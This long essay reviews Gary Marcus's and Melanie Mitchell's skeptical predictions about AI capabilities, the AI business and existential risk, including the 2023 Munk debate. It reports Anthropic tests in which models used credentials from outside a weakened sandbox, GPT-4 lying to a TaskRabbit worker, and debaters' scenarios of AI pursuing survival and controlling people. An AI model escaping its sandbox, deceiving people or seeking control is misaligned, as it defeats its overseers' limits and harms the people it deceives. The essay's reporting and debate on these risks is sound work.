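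OpenAI's own records provide more direct evidence about scaling. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company published the loss of its base models over several years, measured on its own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The data contradict Marcus's expectation of slower progress, but they don't show that scale alone caused the acceleration, because they don't separate the gains from larger models from those from better methods.

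In 2022 Marcus also objected that predicting text is not the same as understanding it. Mathematics is a good test of this, because a plausible but wrong proof fails when a computer checks it. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched its hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the revised tier.

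Models also began to solve problems that nobody had solved. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. The proof allowed a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reported that it seemed to qualify for a million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with heavy help from AI, released a proof that used no outside force.

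The same month, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof covers a more general version of the hypothesis and took 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson ironically titled his post on the result *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Marcus had quoted the phrase "stochastic parrots", from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, with approval in his 2022 essay, where it meant systems that repeat a great deal and understand little.

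Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But he argued that AI could not have done it alone, because an exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months. Real AGI, he argued, would not have needed the mathematician. This is a fair point about the Riemann proof, and probably disqualifies it as the Nobel-caliber discovery in his bet. The point applies much less to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which the agents found in less than four days.

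NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians considered that proof, a 166-page manuscript, correct but had learned very little from it. This is a different weakness in a candidate, because a discovery can change how scientists think only if they can understand it. The judges will have to decide whether the difficulty of the math problem makes up for that.

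### The errors that remain

Marcus still has a case on reliability. A time horizon of 27 hours means that models fail about half the tasks of that length, and an employer would not keep a contractor with that record unless someone could easily check the work. Models also do best on tasks with checkable answers, like METR's. No program can check an obituary or a piece of business advice the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can verify and its performance on open-ended ones.

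The models also remain hard to control, as Marcus predicted for GPT-4, although they are improving. Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Even the lower rate could mean many incidents for an agent that millions of people use.

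Marcus's own recent evidence is less direct. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published in November, Marcus (2026) cited studies in which companies got little return on their AI spending, but a project can lose money for reasons other than bad answers, such as high prices or poor management. He also acknowledged an argument that reliability was improving, a noticeable change from 2022, when he wrote of "zero qualitative change" from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

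### Does the progress vindicate neurosymbolic AI?

Marcus's main defense is that the systems now succeeding are no longer pure language models. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a summary of a 2026 stage interview, he believes large AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods while still saying publicly that scaling will be enough. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Running the program is symbol manipulation in the sense of his 2022 essay, because the computer applies the same explicit operations to any input. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he compared language models to fast, automatic thinking and classical AI to slow deliberation, and said the human mind gets better results by combining the two.

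Proof checkers such as Lean fit this defense well. If a model invents a step, Lean rejects it and the model can try something else, so a mathematician who trusts Lean doesn't have to trust the model. This practical remedy for hallucination comes from the symbolic tradition that Marcus had accused deep learning researchers of trying to banish. Lean's users have also spent years building a library of formal mathematics, the sort of explicit knowledge he wanted AI systems to have.

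The reply is that the same neural networks write the code and the proofs. Lean can reject a bad step in a proof, but it does not supply the idea for a good one. People also use calculators and computers, and are still credited with the thinking. In 2022 Marcus expected progress to come from researchers building knowledge and rules into the machine, as the winners of the NetHack competition had done, but in 2026 much of it came from networks that had learned to use general-purpose tools.

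The companies have not published some of the facts needed to judge how much symbolic tools contributed. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, and Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, asked whether the model had written each proof in one attempt, with Lean only confirming it, or had gone back and forth with Lean many times. The network did nearly all the reasoning in the first case, but in the second the proofs also depended on a search through rejected attempts, and the method may not transfer to subjects without a checker. Marcus wrote that the system could be a real step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean with "no generality whatsoever", and that OpenAI had said too little for anyone to tell.

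Marcus was right that language models would do better with symbolic tools, but wrong to treat that as a reason to doubt the networks themselves. They turned out to be much better at using the tools than his examples from 2020 and 2022 suggested.

### Scoring the predictions

Marcus's claim about scaling needs two separate scores because he applied it to both the effect of adding data and computing power and the speed of AI progress in general. His critics usually answered the broader claim, and he often retreated to the narrower one.

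| Prediction | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress will slow as scaling runs out (2022, 2024) | Wrong | Time horizons kept doubling, and loss fell faster in 2026 than before |
| More data and computing alone will bring less and less (2022, 2024) | Undecided | Companies improved their methods at the same time, so nobody outside can separate the effects |
| Hallucination and unpredictable errors will persist (2022 to 2026) | Right | They remain, though less often on tasks that software can check |
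| AGI will not come from language models alone (2022 to 2026) | Undecided | The leading systems use tools, and people disagree about what would count as AGI |
| Seven predictions for GPT-4 (2022) | Five right, one partly right, one undecided | Developers connected it to other software; the forecast about AGI is still open |
| No AGI in 2025 | Right | No system could do most intellectual work reliably |
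| GPT-5 shows that pure scaling will not lead to AGI (2025) | Undecided | The model was a modest advance, but one release could not settle the question |
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Undecided | Unreliability on open-ended work favors him so far, but 2027 remains |
| AI will do fewer than eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Undecided | The deadline is a year away, and the creative tasks favor him |

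## Marcus's predictions about the AI business

Marcus also doubts that generative AI will ever repay its investors. This prediction is largely separate from his forecasts about what models can do, because a company can build a better model every year and still lose money on each one.

### The argument, 2023 to 2024

In *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?*, published in August 2023, Marcus argued that investors were valuing AI companies as if they would serve trillion-dollar markets, while the industry's revenue was rumored to be in the hundreds of millions. Revenue might grow a thousandfold, he wrote, but that was "mighty speculative". Most of the existing revenue came from help with programming and writing. He expected programmers to keep paying because they could catch the errors. Students had little money, and other customers would become discouraged, like the lawyer whom a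 judge had reprimanded for relying on ChatGPT's legal research. Marcus and the investor Roger McNamee could think of only one use that looked economically compelling, search, and hallucination was a huge obstacle there. Unless someone fixed it, he thought, the industry probably would not earn a trillion dollars a year. He warned that OpenAI might struggle to live up to its $29 billion valuation, and that shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips for most large models, might fall.

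In the post, Marcus also feared that the United States was delaying consumer protection and risking a conflict with China, possibly even a war over Taiwan, for the sake of a technology that might disappoint.

Its economic argument relied mainly on unreliability and mentioned competitors only in passing. Marcus later recalled that he had set out the argument about competition in his next article. His follow-up eleven days later, *The Rise and Fall of ChatGPT?*, covered companies' trouble in deploying AI and the lawsuits against OpenAI. By January 2024 Marcus was writing that "OpenAI lacks both profits and a moat", a moat being an advantage that stops competitors from catching up. That March Marcus forecast price wars, and in November 2024 he connected these claims in a passage that the website Mind Matters quotes. The full argument has six steps:

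1. AI companies use similar methods and train on similar data.
2. Their models therefore end up about equally good, and nobody keeps a technical lead.
3. Companies selling interchangeable products compete by cutting prices, which keeps revenue low.
4. Chips and training remain expensive, so there is little or no profit.
5. Unreliability limits what customers gain from the models, and so what they will pay.
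6. When investors realize this, the bubble bursts, and even Nvidia suffers.

Marcus reviewed his 2024 forecasts and judged his predictions of a price war, little moat and modest profits to be "pretty much right on the money". He made an exception to the profit prediction for hardware companies such as Nvidia.

### The November 2026 posts and Anthropic's public offering

On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. *What we know about Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim CEO* (Scribner, 2026) said he left after revelations about two affairs, one with an employee who reported to him and one with a former executive at a company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia products. *It’s a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026) said Nvidia's shares fell more than 14 percent when trading opened, then recovered to a loss of about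 7 percent.

Huang's resignation mattered to the rest of the industry because Nvidia had been financing its own customers. His interim successor, finance chief Colette Kress, had challenged some of his bets. Reuters reported that a proposed $250 billion plan to support an OpenAI data center project in Ohio had ended up at $120 billion (*Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

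The next day Marcus wrote that AI companies would be in trouble if Nvidia stopped acting like "everybody's banker". On 16 November, in *Game over, man?*, he concluded that "it pretty much looks like game over for the current AI bubble". He argued that Nvidia could not keep selling chips forever to companies that made no profit from them. He thought the midterm elections had also contributed by ending the companies' easy treatment in Washington. He admitted to one mistake, greatly underestimating how long inflated valuations would last.

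Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. In *Just say no to Anthropic’s IPO*, on 10 November, Marcus said he would not buy them. The company was seeking a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, and he expected it to get a bit less. Three days later he thought it would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion.

On 19 November, three days after Marcus declared the bubble over, Anthropic completed the largest public offering in history. It raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Munich Eye's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% on Debut After Record $81.3 Billion IPO* gave the price as $83 a share, above the advertised range of $70 to $78. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026) reported that the company's value briefly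 passed $2 trillion that day and that the shares closed at $97.17.

Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that US indexes hit seven-month lows the same day. That afternoon Marcus published *It doesn’t look Anthropic’s IPO is going to save the tech industry*, and he was right on that narrower point. The Munich Eye reported that Anthropic's own shares fell about 6 percent in premarket trading the next morning. By 4 December they were at about $120, 45 percent above the offer price, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Nvidia fell 8 percent that day, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12 percent.

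Investors had therefore turned against some AI companies but not all of them. If the bubble had popped, they would not normally have paid more than the seller first asked in the biggest share sale ever. Over a longer period, the evidence is worse for Marcus. Tangermann noted that Nvidia's shares had fallen back to their July 2025 price, which was still more than three times their price when Marcus first warned about them.

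### Competition and prices

Marcus was right that OpenAI would lose its lead. Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* that by August 2026 OpenAI was behind Anthropic, which had no product on the market four years earlier, and that the gap was growing. Forlini reported in December that Google was also taking market share and that Amazon's new open model had been well received in its first days.

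Technical secrets do not seem to protect AI companies for long, but having more money than competitors might. In 2024 Futurism cited a Reuters estimate that training a large model could cost tens of millions of dollars. In November 2026 Marcus cited a social media post that put the cost of developing the whole Claude 5.5 family at $10 billion. Even if that figure is far too high, very few companies can afford to compete with the leaders, and Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI was among those that pulled back from training large models. Three or four rich competitors can still have price wars, but they can also settle into comfortable profits, as makers of large passenger jets have at times.

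Cheap alternatives are available, and Marcus wrote in November 2026 that prices were lower than three years earlier. Landymore (2026) reports in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* that many business customers have capped their spending or begun mixing in cheaper Chinese models.

Revenue still rose as AI got cheaper, because customers used so much more of it. Landymore mentioned a company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month. By the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was roughly $50 billion a year. That was at least 50 times what the whole industry was rumored to earn when Marcus wrote the "dud" post, and more than OpenAI's valuation at the time. Marcus had also written that programming and copywriting were not "remotely enough" to support the valuations of 2023. Coding tools later became one of the industry's best sources of income and helped make Anthropic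 worth more than 50 times what OpenAI was worth in 2023.

Growth has slowed since the middle of 2026. OpenAI's $50 billion was about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its internal target. Marcus pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew by 147 percent in the second quarter but by only 47 percent in the third. The Information had reported a similar slowdown in *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation*. Growth of 47 percent a quarter, if it continued, would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. It is hard to call a product a dud when its revenue is growing that fast, even if the company falls well short of its investors' hopes.

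### Profits and losses

The prediction about profits has held up best. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter. Forlini reported that the company expected to burn $45 billion in cash over the year. It was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at that rate, so a crisis is possible but not imminent.

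Anthropic's position is stronger. OpenAI lost more in that quarter than Anthropic had lost on its operations in its entire history. Marcus acknowledged that Anthropic had possibly had one profitable quarter, which he attributed to heavy subsidies, and stressed that the company had nearly $900 billion in future liabilities. But a contract to buy computing power over many years is different from a debt for money already spent, because the company gets something it can sell. Anthropic will still have to pay for the computing power if its customers stop wanting it.

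Most of the profit so far has gone to the companies that sell chips. Scribner put Nvidia's revenue for its last complete fiscal year at nearly $215.9 billion. Marcus replies that those profits are other companies' losses, so they cannot last unless the chip buyers start making money too.

### What customers get for their money

In August 2023, Marcus quoted an S&P Global survey as early evidence about customers. In the survey, 28 percent of respondents had an AI project running at enterprise scale and 31 percent were still at the pilot stage. Slow adoption was to be expected less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the studies of poor returns that he cited in 2026 are more relevant. He also described a "Klarna effect", named after a payments company, in which companies make extravagant claims about AI and then rehire people. These reversals show that some companies expected too much of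 AI, but they don't show how common this was.

Business spending on AI is indirect evidence of how much businesses think they gain from it. OpenAI told Forlini that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026. Landymore cites insiders who say that customers have not increased their spending on OpenAI's products since then. The spending caps suggest that many businesses doubted whether using still more AI was worth the price, which fits Marcus's doubts about returns. Landymore attributed the caps to the cost of the tools, so they do not show that businesses were responding to errors.

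### Debt and circular financing

In 2023 Marcus worried about startups that might run out of investors' money, and by November 2026 he was worried about lenders too. He quoted the journalist Carl Quintanilla, who had posted that banks were dumping AI loans, buyers of technology bonds wanted no more, and the industry would have to pay much more to borrow the trillions of dollars it still needed. A single post is weak evidence about a whole credit market. Marcus also complained that circular financing made it hard to tell how well the industry was really doing.

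Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a data center company that spends the money on the investor's chips. The chip maker reports higher sales, which raises its share price and makes the next investment easier. If demand from outside customers arrives in time, the arrangement has only sped up construction. If it doesn't, the chip maker loses both its investment and its customer. A bank that lent to either company may have taken on the same risk twice.

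Gary Gensler, an economist and former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, shared Marcus's view that investors had gone too far. Landymore quotes him saying "It's already a bubble" and citing infrastructure spending that some estimates put at $800 billion a year.

### What share prices and revenue can show

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn and how much they will pay now for those earnings. It can fall because of a scandal, an election or higher interest rates, none of which makes a model less accurate. Investors can also be right about a technology and pay too much for it. The Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, while use of the internet kept growing. The Financial Times columnist John Thornhill made this point in reply to the "dud" post. He expected most of the startups to fail, as Marcus had predicted,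 but wondered which of their inventions would last. A crash would not end Marcus's other worries, because criminals could keep using the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

High revenue is just as poor a guide to whether the investment pays, because a company can sell a lot by charging less than its costs. OpenAI's figure is also a run rate, which projects a short period's revenue over a year, and the company would not tell Forlini how it calculates it. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that AI shares had fallen in October on a report that the rate was much lower than people believed.

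Suppose that the $800 billion of infrastructure built in one year lasts five years, and that its owners want a return of 10 percent a year. The infrastructure would have to bring in about $211 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. Five years of building at that pace would require about $1 trillion a year, the figure Marcus doubted in 2023. The true requirement could be considerably lower, because buildings last longer than chips and companies such as Google will earn part of their return through advertising, but it would still be many times OpenAI's revenue.

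Marcus set few thresholds or deadlines for these predictions. The results below would settle them.

| Claim | What would settle it | By when |
|---|---|---|
| No company can keep a technical lead | Wrong if one company stays ahead on independent tests, and charges more than its rivals, for two years | End of 2028 |
| Price wars will keep revenue low | Already wrong about revenue, which rose enormously | December 2026 |
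| AI developers will not make lasting profits | Wrong if Anthropic or OpenAI reports two full years of operating profit without help from suppliers | Early 2029, when the 2028 accounts are due |
| Unreliability will limit customers' gains | Wrong if controlled studies find gains well above the cost of AI in work that software cannot check | End of 2027 |
| The bubble popped in November 2026 | Right if leading AI shares, including Anthropic's, are far below their November 2026 prices and AI companies struggle to raise money | November 2027 |
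| The investment will not pay | Right if data centers built in 2026 have earned less than they cost to build, finance and run | About 2031 |

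## Melanie Mitchell in the 2023 Munk debate on existential risk

On 22 June 2023, Melanie Mitchell took part in a Toronto debate on the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat". She argued against it with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Yoshua Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead the campaign for the pause letter. Munk Debates, a Canadian series whose audience votes before and after each event, organized the debate. According to its *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the evening sold out.

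Mitchell had already debated the subject with Stuart Russell on the Munk Debates podcast. According to CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), Russell defended the resolution that the pursuit of "true AI" is one of the great existential risks of the age. According to Munk Debates' *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* (2021), Mitchell's side argued that AI was nowhere close to understanding and generalizing as humans do, that it might never get there, and that unsubstantiated fears were hindering research into human intelligence. In 2023 Mitchell still thought AI was far from human understanding, but her main complaint about the fears was now that they drew attention away from harm AI was already doing.

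### The case for the resolution

Shortly before the debate, the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four speakers for The Hub, a Canadian news site. Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. A machine could pursue a goal that conflicted with human goals, much as people have driven species extinct by cutting down rainforests for money. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible could order an obedient superintelligence to do it. Or companies, armies and governments could hand their decisions to machines to keep up with rivals, until people had no control and were no longer economically useful.

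Bengio explained how a machine could turn against people without malice. Surviving would help it achieve almost any goal, and controlling its surroundings, including the people in them, would help it survive. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself and did not know when superhuman AI would arrive. But he wanted safety work to start at once, even if superhuman AI was 30 years away, because governments had taken decades to do very little about climate change.

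### Mitchell's case

Mitchell told The Hub that the AI systems of 2023 had no agency or desires and were tools that people used. She said that people learn how the world works by acting on it from infancy, and that much of what they learn is never written down. Language models learn passively from text, so she did not think they could have the same kind of knowledge.

She also thought the press exaggerated what the systems did by themselves. Her example was the report that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a Captcha and lied to him. Marcus had cited this report in March as a sign of danger. Mitchell looked into it and found that GPT-4 could not use the web and that a person had guided it throughout, suggested using the odd-job site TaskRabbit, and typed everything in. Her correction weakens the story as evidence that GPT-4 acted independently, though in OpenAI's account GPT-4 did make up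 the lie that it had poor eyesight.

According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automated summary of the recording, Mitchell went through the disaster scenarios one at a time. She repeated her 2019 objection to Russell's climate example, arguing that a machine smarter than people in every way would not lack common sense. She added that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had also predicted superintelligent machines and been wrong.

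Mitchell told The Hub that misuse by "bad actors" was the only plausible scenario, but she did not think AI would give them a new way to destroy humanity. In the debate, she said that terrorists could already find instructions for weapons online, and that an attack on that scale would have to get past many layers of institutions and technology. She told Griffiths that complex systems such as societies are fragile but also resilient. This argument is fairly good against a small group with a chatbot, but less convincing against the attacker Tegmark described, whose machine could itself do the planning and research needed to get past those layers.

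Griffiths also asked Mitchell about Tegmark's third scenario, in which people gradually let machines decide everything. She saw no evidence that AI would soon be capable and autonomous enough to replace people in every part of life.

Finally, she argued that talk of extinction was itself harmful because it took attention from disinformation, bias and lost jobs, and could lead governments to block useful AI in science, health care and education. She compared this to restricting vaccines because of unfounded speculation about their risks. The comparison is weak, because vaccine makers test their products in trials before selling them, which nobody can do with a machine that does not exist yet.

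### Where Mitchell and LeCun disagreed

Mitchell and LeCun voted the same way, but their reasons were hard to reconcile. LeCun expected people to build machines as intelligent as themselves. He compared making those machines safe to making jet engines safe, a long and difficult job that engineers would eventually finish.

| Question | Mitchell | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Is human-level AI coming? | Not in the foreseeable future | Yes, but not from language models alone |
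| Why would a machine not turn on people? | Existing systems want nothing, and a truly intelligent one would understand what people meant | Engineers will build machines to be subservient, with no drive to dominate |
| What about people who misuse AI? | AI adds little to what they can already do, and society is resilient | Good people will have more powerful AI |
| What does alarm cost? | Attention to present harms, and some of AI's benefits | Openness and innovation |

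LeCun therefore had an answer if Mitchell was wrong about timing, but it depended on a design he admitted nobody had built. He also told The Hub that if language models reached human-level intelligence through scaling, they would be "intrinsically unsafe". He bet that they would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that were easier to control. In December 2026, with a year and a half left, the leading AI systems were still built around language models.

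### The vote

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience voted for the resolution and 33 percent against. 92 percent said they might change their minds. At the end, the voting application failed. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, could not see a clear winner and called it a draw for the time being. Munk Debates then emailed a ballot to everyone who had bought a ticket.

The video of the debate ended with 61 percent of voters disagreeing with LeCun and Mitchell and 39 percent agreeing, but the final tally, which a reader quoted from the organizer's website a little later, was 64 percent to 36 percent. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because the series awards victory to the side that gains support.

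The audience vote showed a net shift of three percentage points toward Mitchell's side. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but more people may have done so. The result would have been the same if 10 percent had moved to Mitchell's side and 7 percent had moved the other way.

Even the net change may not be real. Munk Debates did not say how many people returned the emailed ballot, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't. Even a random sample of 500 audience members would have had a margin of error of about four points. A larger shift would have shown that Mitchell and LeCun were persuasive, not that they were right. Pinker has also objected to formal debates.

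The economist Joshua Gans attended and opposed the resolution both before and after the debate. In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, he wrote that none of the speakers convinced him because they were all "too superficial". He thought Bengio and Mitchell agreed more than they realized and differed mainly in being pessimistic or optimistic, with no solid evidence to resolve the difference. LeCun's request that people trust the engineers made him nervous.

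The wording of the resolution made the vote even harder to interpret, because a "threat" can mean something that might happen or something that probably will. In his closing speech, Tegmark told the audience that any probability above zero was enough to vote for the resolution. Mitchell said that the probability was very low and that there was no scientific evidence of a threat in the foreseeable future. A listener who put the risk at 1 percent could have agreed with her about the odds and still voted for the resolution.

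### Replies from people who fear AI

Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who writes about AI safety, wrote in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) that he had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily, and admitted that he was "heavily biased". He accused Mitchell and LeCun of relying on rules of thumb, such as that people have always been afraid of new technology, and thought Mitchell was dismissive when she called her opponents' concerns ungrounded speculation. He also suggested that her firmness had helped LeCun by making him seem moderate. One of his readers disagreed about who had the better arguments and thought Tegmark had attacked straw men. Tim Scarfe and David Foster said on the podcast MLST that Tegmark had never given a credible mechanism for extinction.

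Von Wendt's review originally gave Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio corrected him in the comments. The figure was the probability of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no contact with work on AI safety. The two probabilities can be very different. For example, if the chance of superhuman AI is 30 percent, and the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe is 20 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 6 percent. Mitchell mostly disputed the chance that superhuman AI would arrive, while LeCun disputed the chance that it would cause a catastrophe.

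The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, listed five ways in which the two sides had talked past each other:

1. LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the risk so that someone would solve it. In the same way, fire rarely spreads through a modern city, but the fire chief has to treat it as a serious danger.
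2. The speakers kept arguing about how soon dangerous AI would come, and whether it would come from language models. The resolution mentioned neither. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the earth in 2123, nobody would refuse to call it an existential threat.
3. Both sides tried to create a general impression of who was sensible, along with making real arguments.
4. They slipped from whether the risk existed to what governments should do about it.
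5. Mitchell in particular slipped from whether the risk existed to whether other problems deserved more attention.

Byrnes objected most to Mitchell's claim that talk of extinction was a distraction. By that logic, he wrote, climate change distracts from obesity, and obesity from something else. He also thought present and future problems overlap somewhat, because the difficulty of inspecting how a large model works makes both biased recommendations and runaway machines harder to prevent. His main objection was that the argument assumed what Mitchell had to prove. If AI has more than a 10 percent chance of causing extinction within 50 years, as Byrnes believed, it deserves attention even if other causes get somewhat less. Mitchell's point has some force because governments and newspapers have limited time, but people can't use it to decide how to divide their attention without some idea of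 the size of each risk.

To change Mitchell's mind, Byrnes would have started with her confidence about timing. He thought nobody should be 99 percent sure that a given advance in AI was more than 30 years away, and he pointed out that governments routinely plan that far ahead for infrastructure and the climate. He also distinguished common sense about facts, such as knowing that mice are smaller than elephants, from common sense about motives, such as caring that it is wrong to murder a friend. A capable sociopath has the first kind and understands the second without acting on it, and a machine might be the same. Mitchell's argument about a superintelligence that misreads its orders therefore has the same gap as Pinker's.

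Mitchell wanted claims about extinction to rest on science and data. In his last point, Byrnes replied by imagining astronomers watching a fleet of alien ships approach the earth. Nobody would have a tested model of what the aliens would do, he argued, but it would be foolish to call the danger negligible. The example shows that a danger can be serious before anyone can measure it, but not that AI is such a danger. The astronomers can see the ships, whereas in 2023 Mitchell doubted that there was any such sign of danger from AI.

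Byrnes agreed with Mitchell that language models were a dead end. He still feared extinction because other researchers were working on causal reasoning, built-in physics and robots, and looking for new ideas. A capability skeptic in the sense used here can consider AI extremely dangerous. Mitchell was calm because she doubted that any line of research would produce a machine that dangerous in the foreseeable future, though she did not say how many years that covered.

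### What AI researchers believe

Bengio's show of hands was tiny, but AI researchers have answered similar questions in larger surveys. In early 2023, people who feared AI often repeated the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that it would kill everyone. Mitchell fact-checked this claim in a blog post. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin recommended her post and criticized Tegmark, among others, for spreading false claims.

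The figure came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, and the popular version overstated the result. Only 738 people replied, about 17 percent of those contacted, so "half of AI researchers" meant about half of those who answered. Of these, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as an example. The median estimate was 5 percent for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That wording would also cover a world in which people survive under the permanent control of machines.

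AI Impacts ran a larger survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The old claim was therefore close to the truth about those who replied, provided that it said "as bad as extinction". Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

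Critics thought the survey's respondents were unrepresentative. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell), the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested that junior researchers and people eager to be heard were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The response rate was 15 percent, which she considered typical or better for a survey of this kind. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had given little or no thought to machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5 percent, so the result was not produced by people already worried about AI.

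Grace's reply deals well with the complaint about who answered. The forecasts are less reliable, because small changes in a question's wording can shift them by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. The date for the same chance was 2116 when the question was about every occupation, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

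The survey cannot show that the risk is 5 percent, and Grace and colleagues warned against treating experts' predictions as reliable. But it is evidence against Mitchell's description of the fear as science fiction, if that implies that few scientists share it. It also gives reason to doubt her confidence about timing, because the 2047 forecast was 13 years earlier than the one from 2022 and fell within the 30 years that Byrnes wanted her to consider foreseeable.

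### After the debate

Mitchell, who spent much of the next few years testing whether AI can reason with abstract concepts, continued to distrust stories about machines with motives of their own. In "Why AI chatbots lie to us", a 2025 column for the journal Science, she explained chatbots' deceptive behavior without assuming that they want anything. She attributed it to their learning to play roles from human writing and to companies then training them to give answers that people like.

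The explanation is plausible, but it is less reassuring about the AI systems of 2026 than it would have been about GPT-4, because an agent that is only playing the part of a saboteur can still delete files. In the Captcha test, a person had to type in every step. By 2026, agents could work for hours on their own, and in Anthropic's tests some used credentials from outside their sandboxes.

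## Melanie Mitchell on whether language models understand

Mitchell's confidence in the Munk debate depended on her belief that language models do not understand the world as people do. She and David Krakauer, a colleague at the Santa Fe Institute, had already examined that belief in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), which described a research community divided in half. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the article in 2023.

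One camp held that networks such as GPT-3 truly understood language and could reason in a general way, though not yet as well as people. Some of its members expected larger networks to close the gap. The other camp said the networks had learned the form of language without its meaning, because they had no experience of the world. A model can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having felt a tickle. This camp also warned of people's tendency to see understanding in any machine that produces human-sounding language, called the Eliza effect after a simple chatbot of the 1960s.

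Mitchell and Krakauer cited a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers. Fifty-one percent agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49 percent disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so a researcher could agree and still think GPT-3 understood nothing.

Mitchell and Krakauer thought that existing models lacked humanlike understanding, but they suggested that a system like DeepMind's AlphaFold might have a new form of understanding. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins from statistical patterns on a scale that no person could manage. This new form would suit problems with enormous amounts of data, while human understanding works better where data are scarce and causes are clear.

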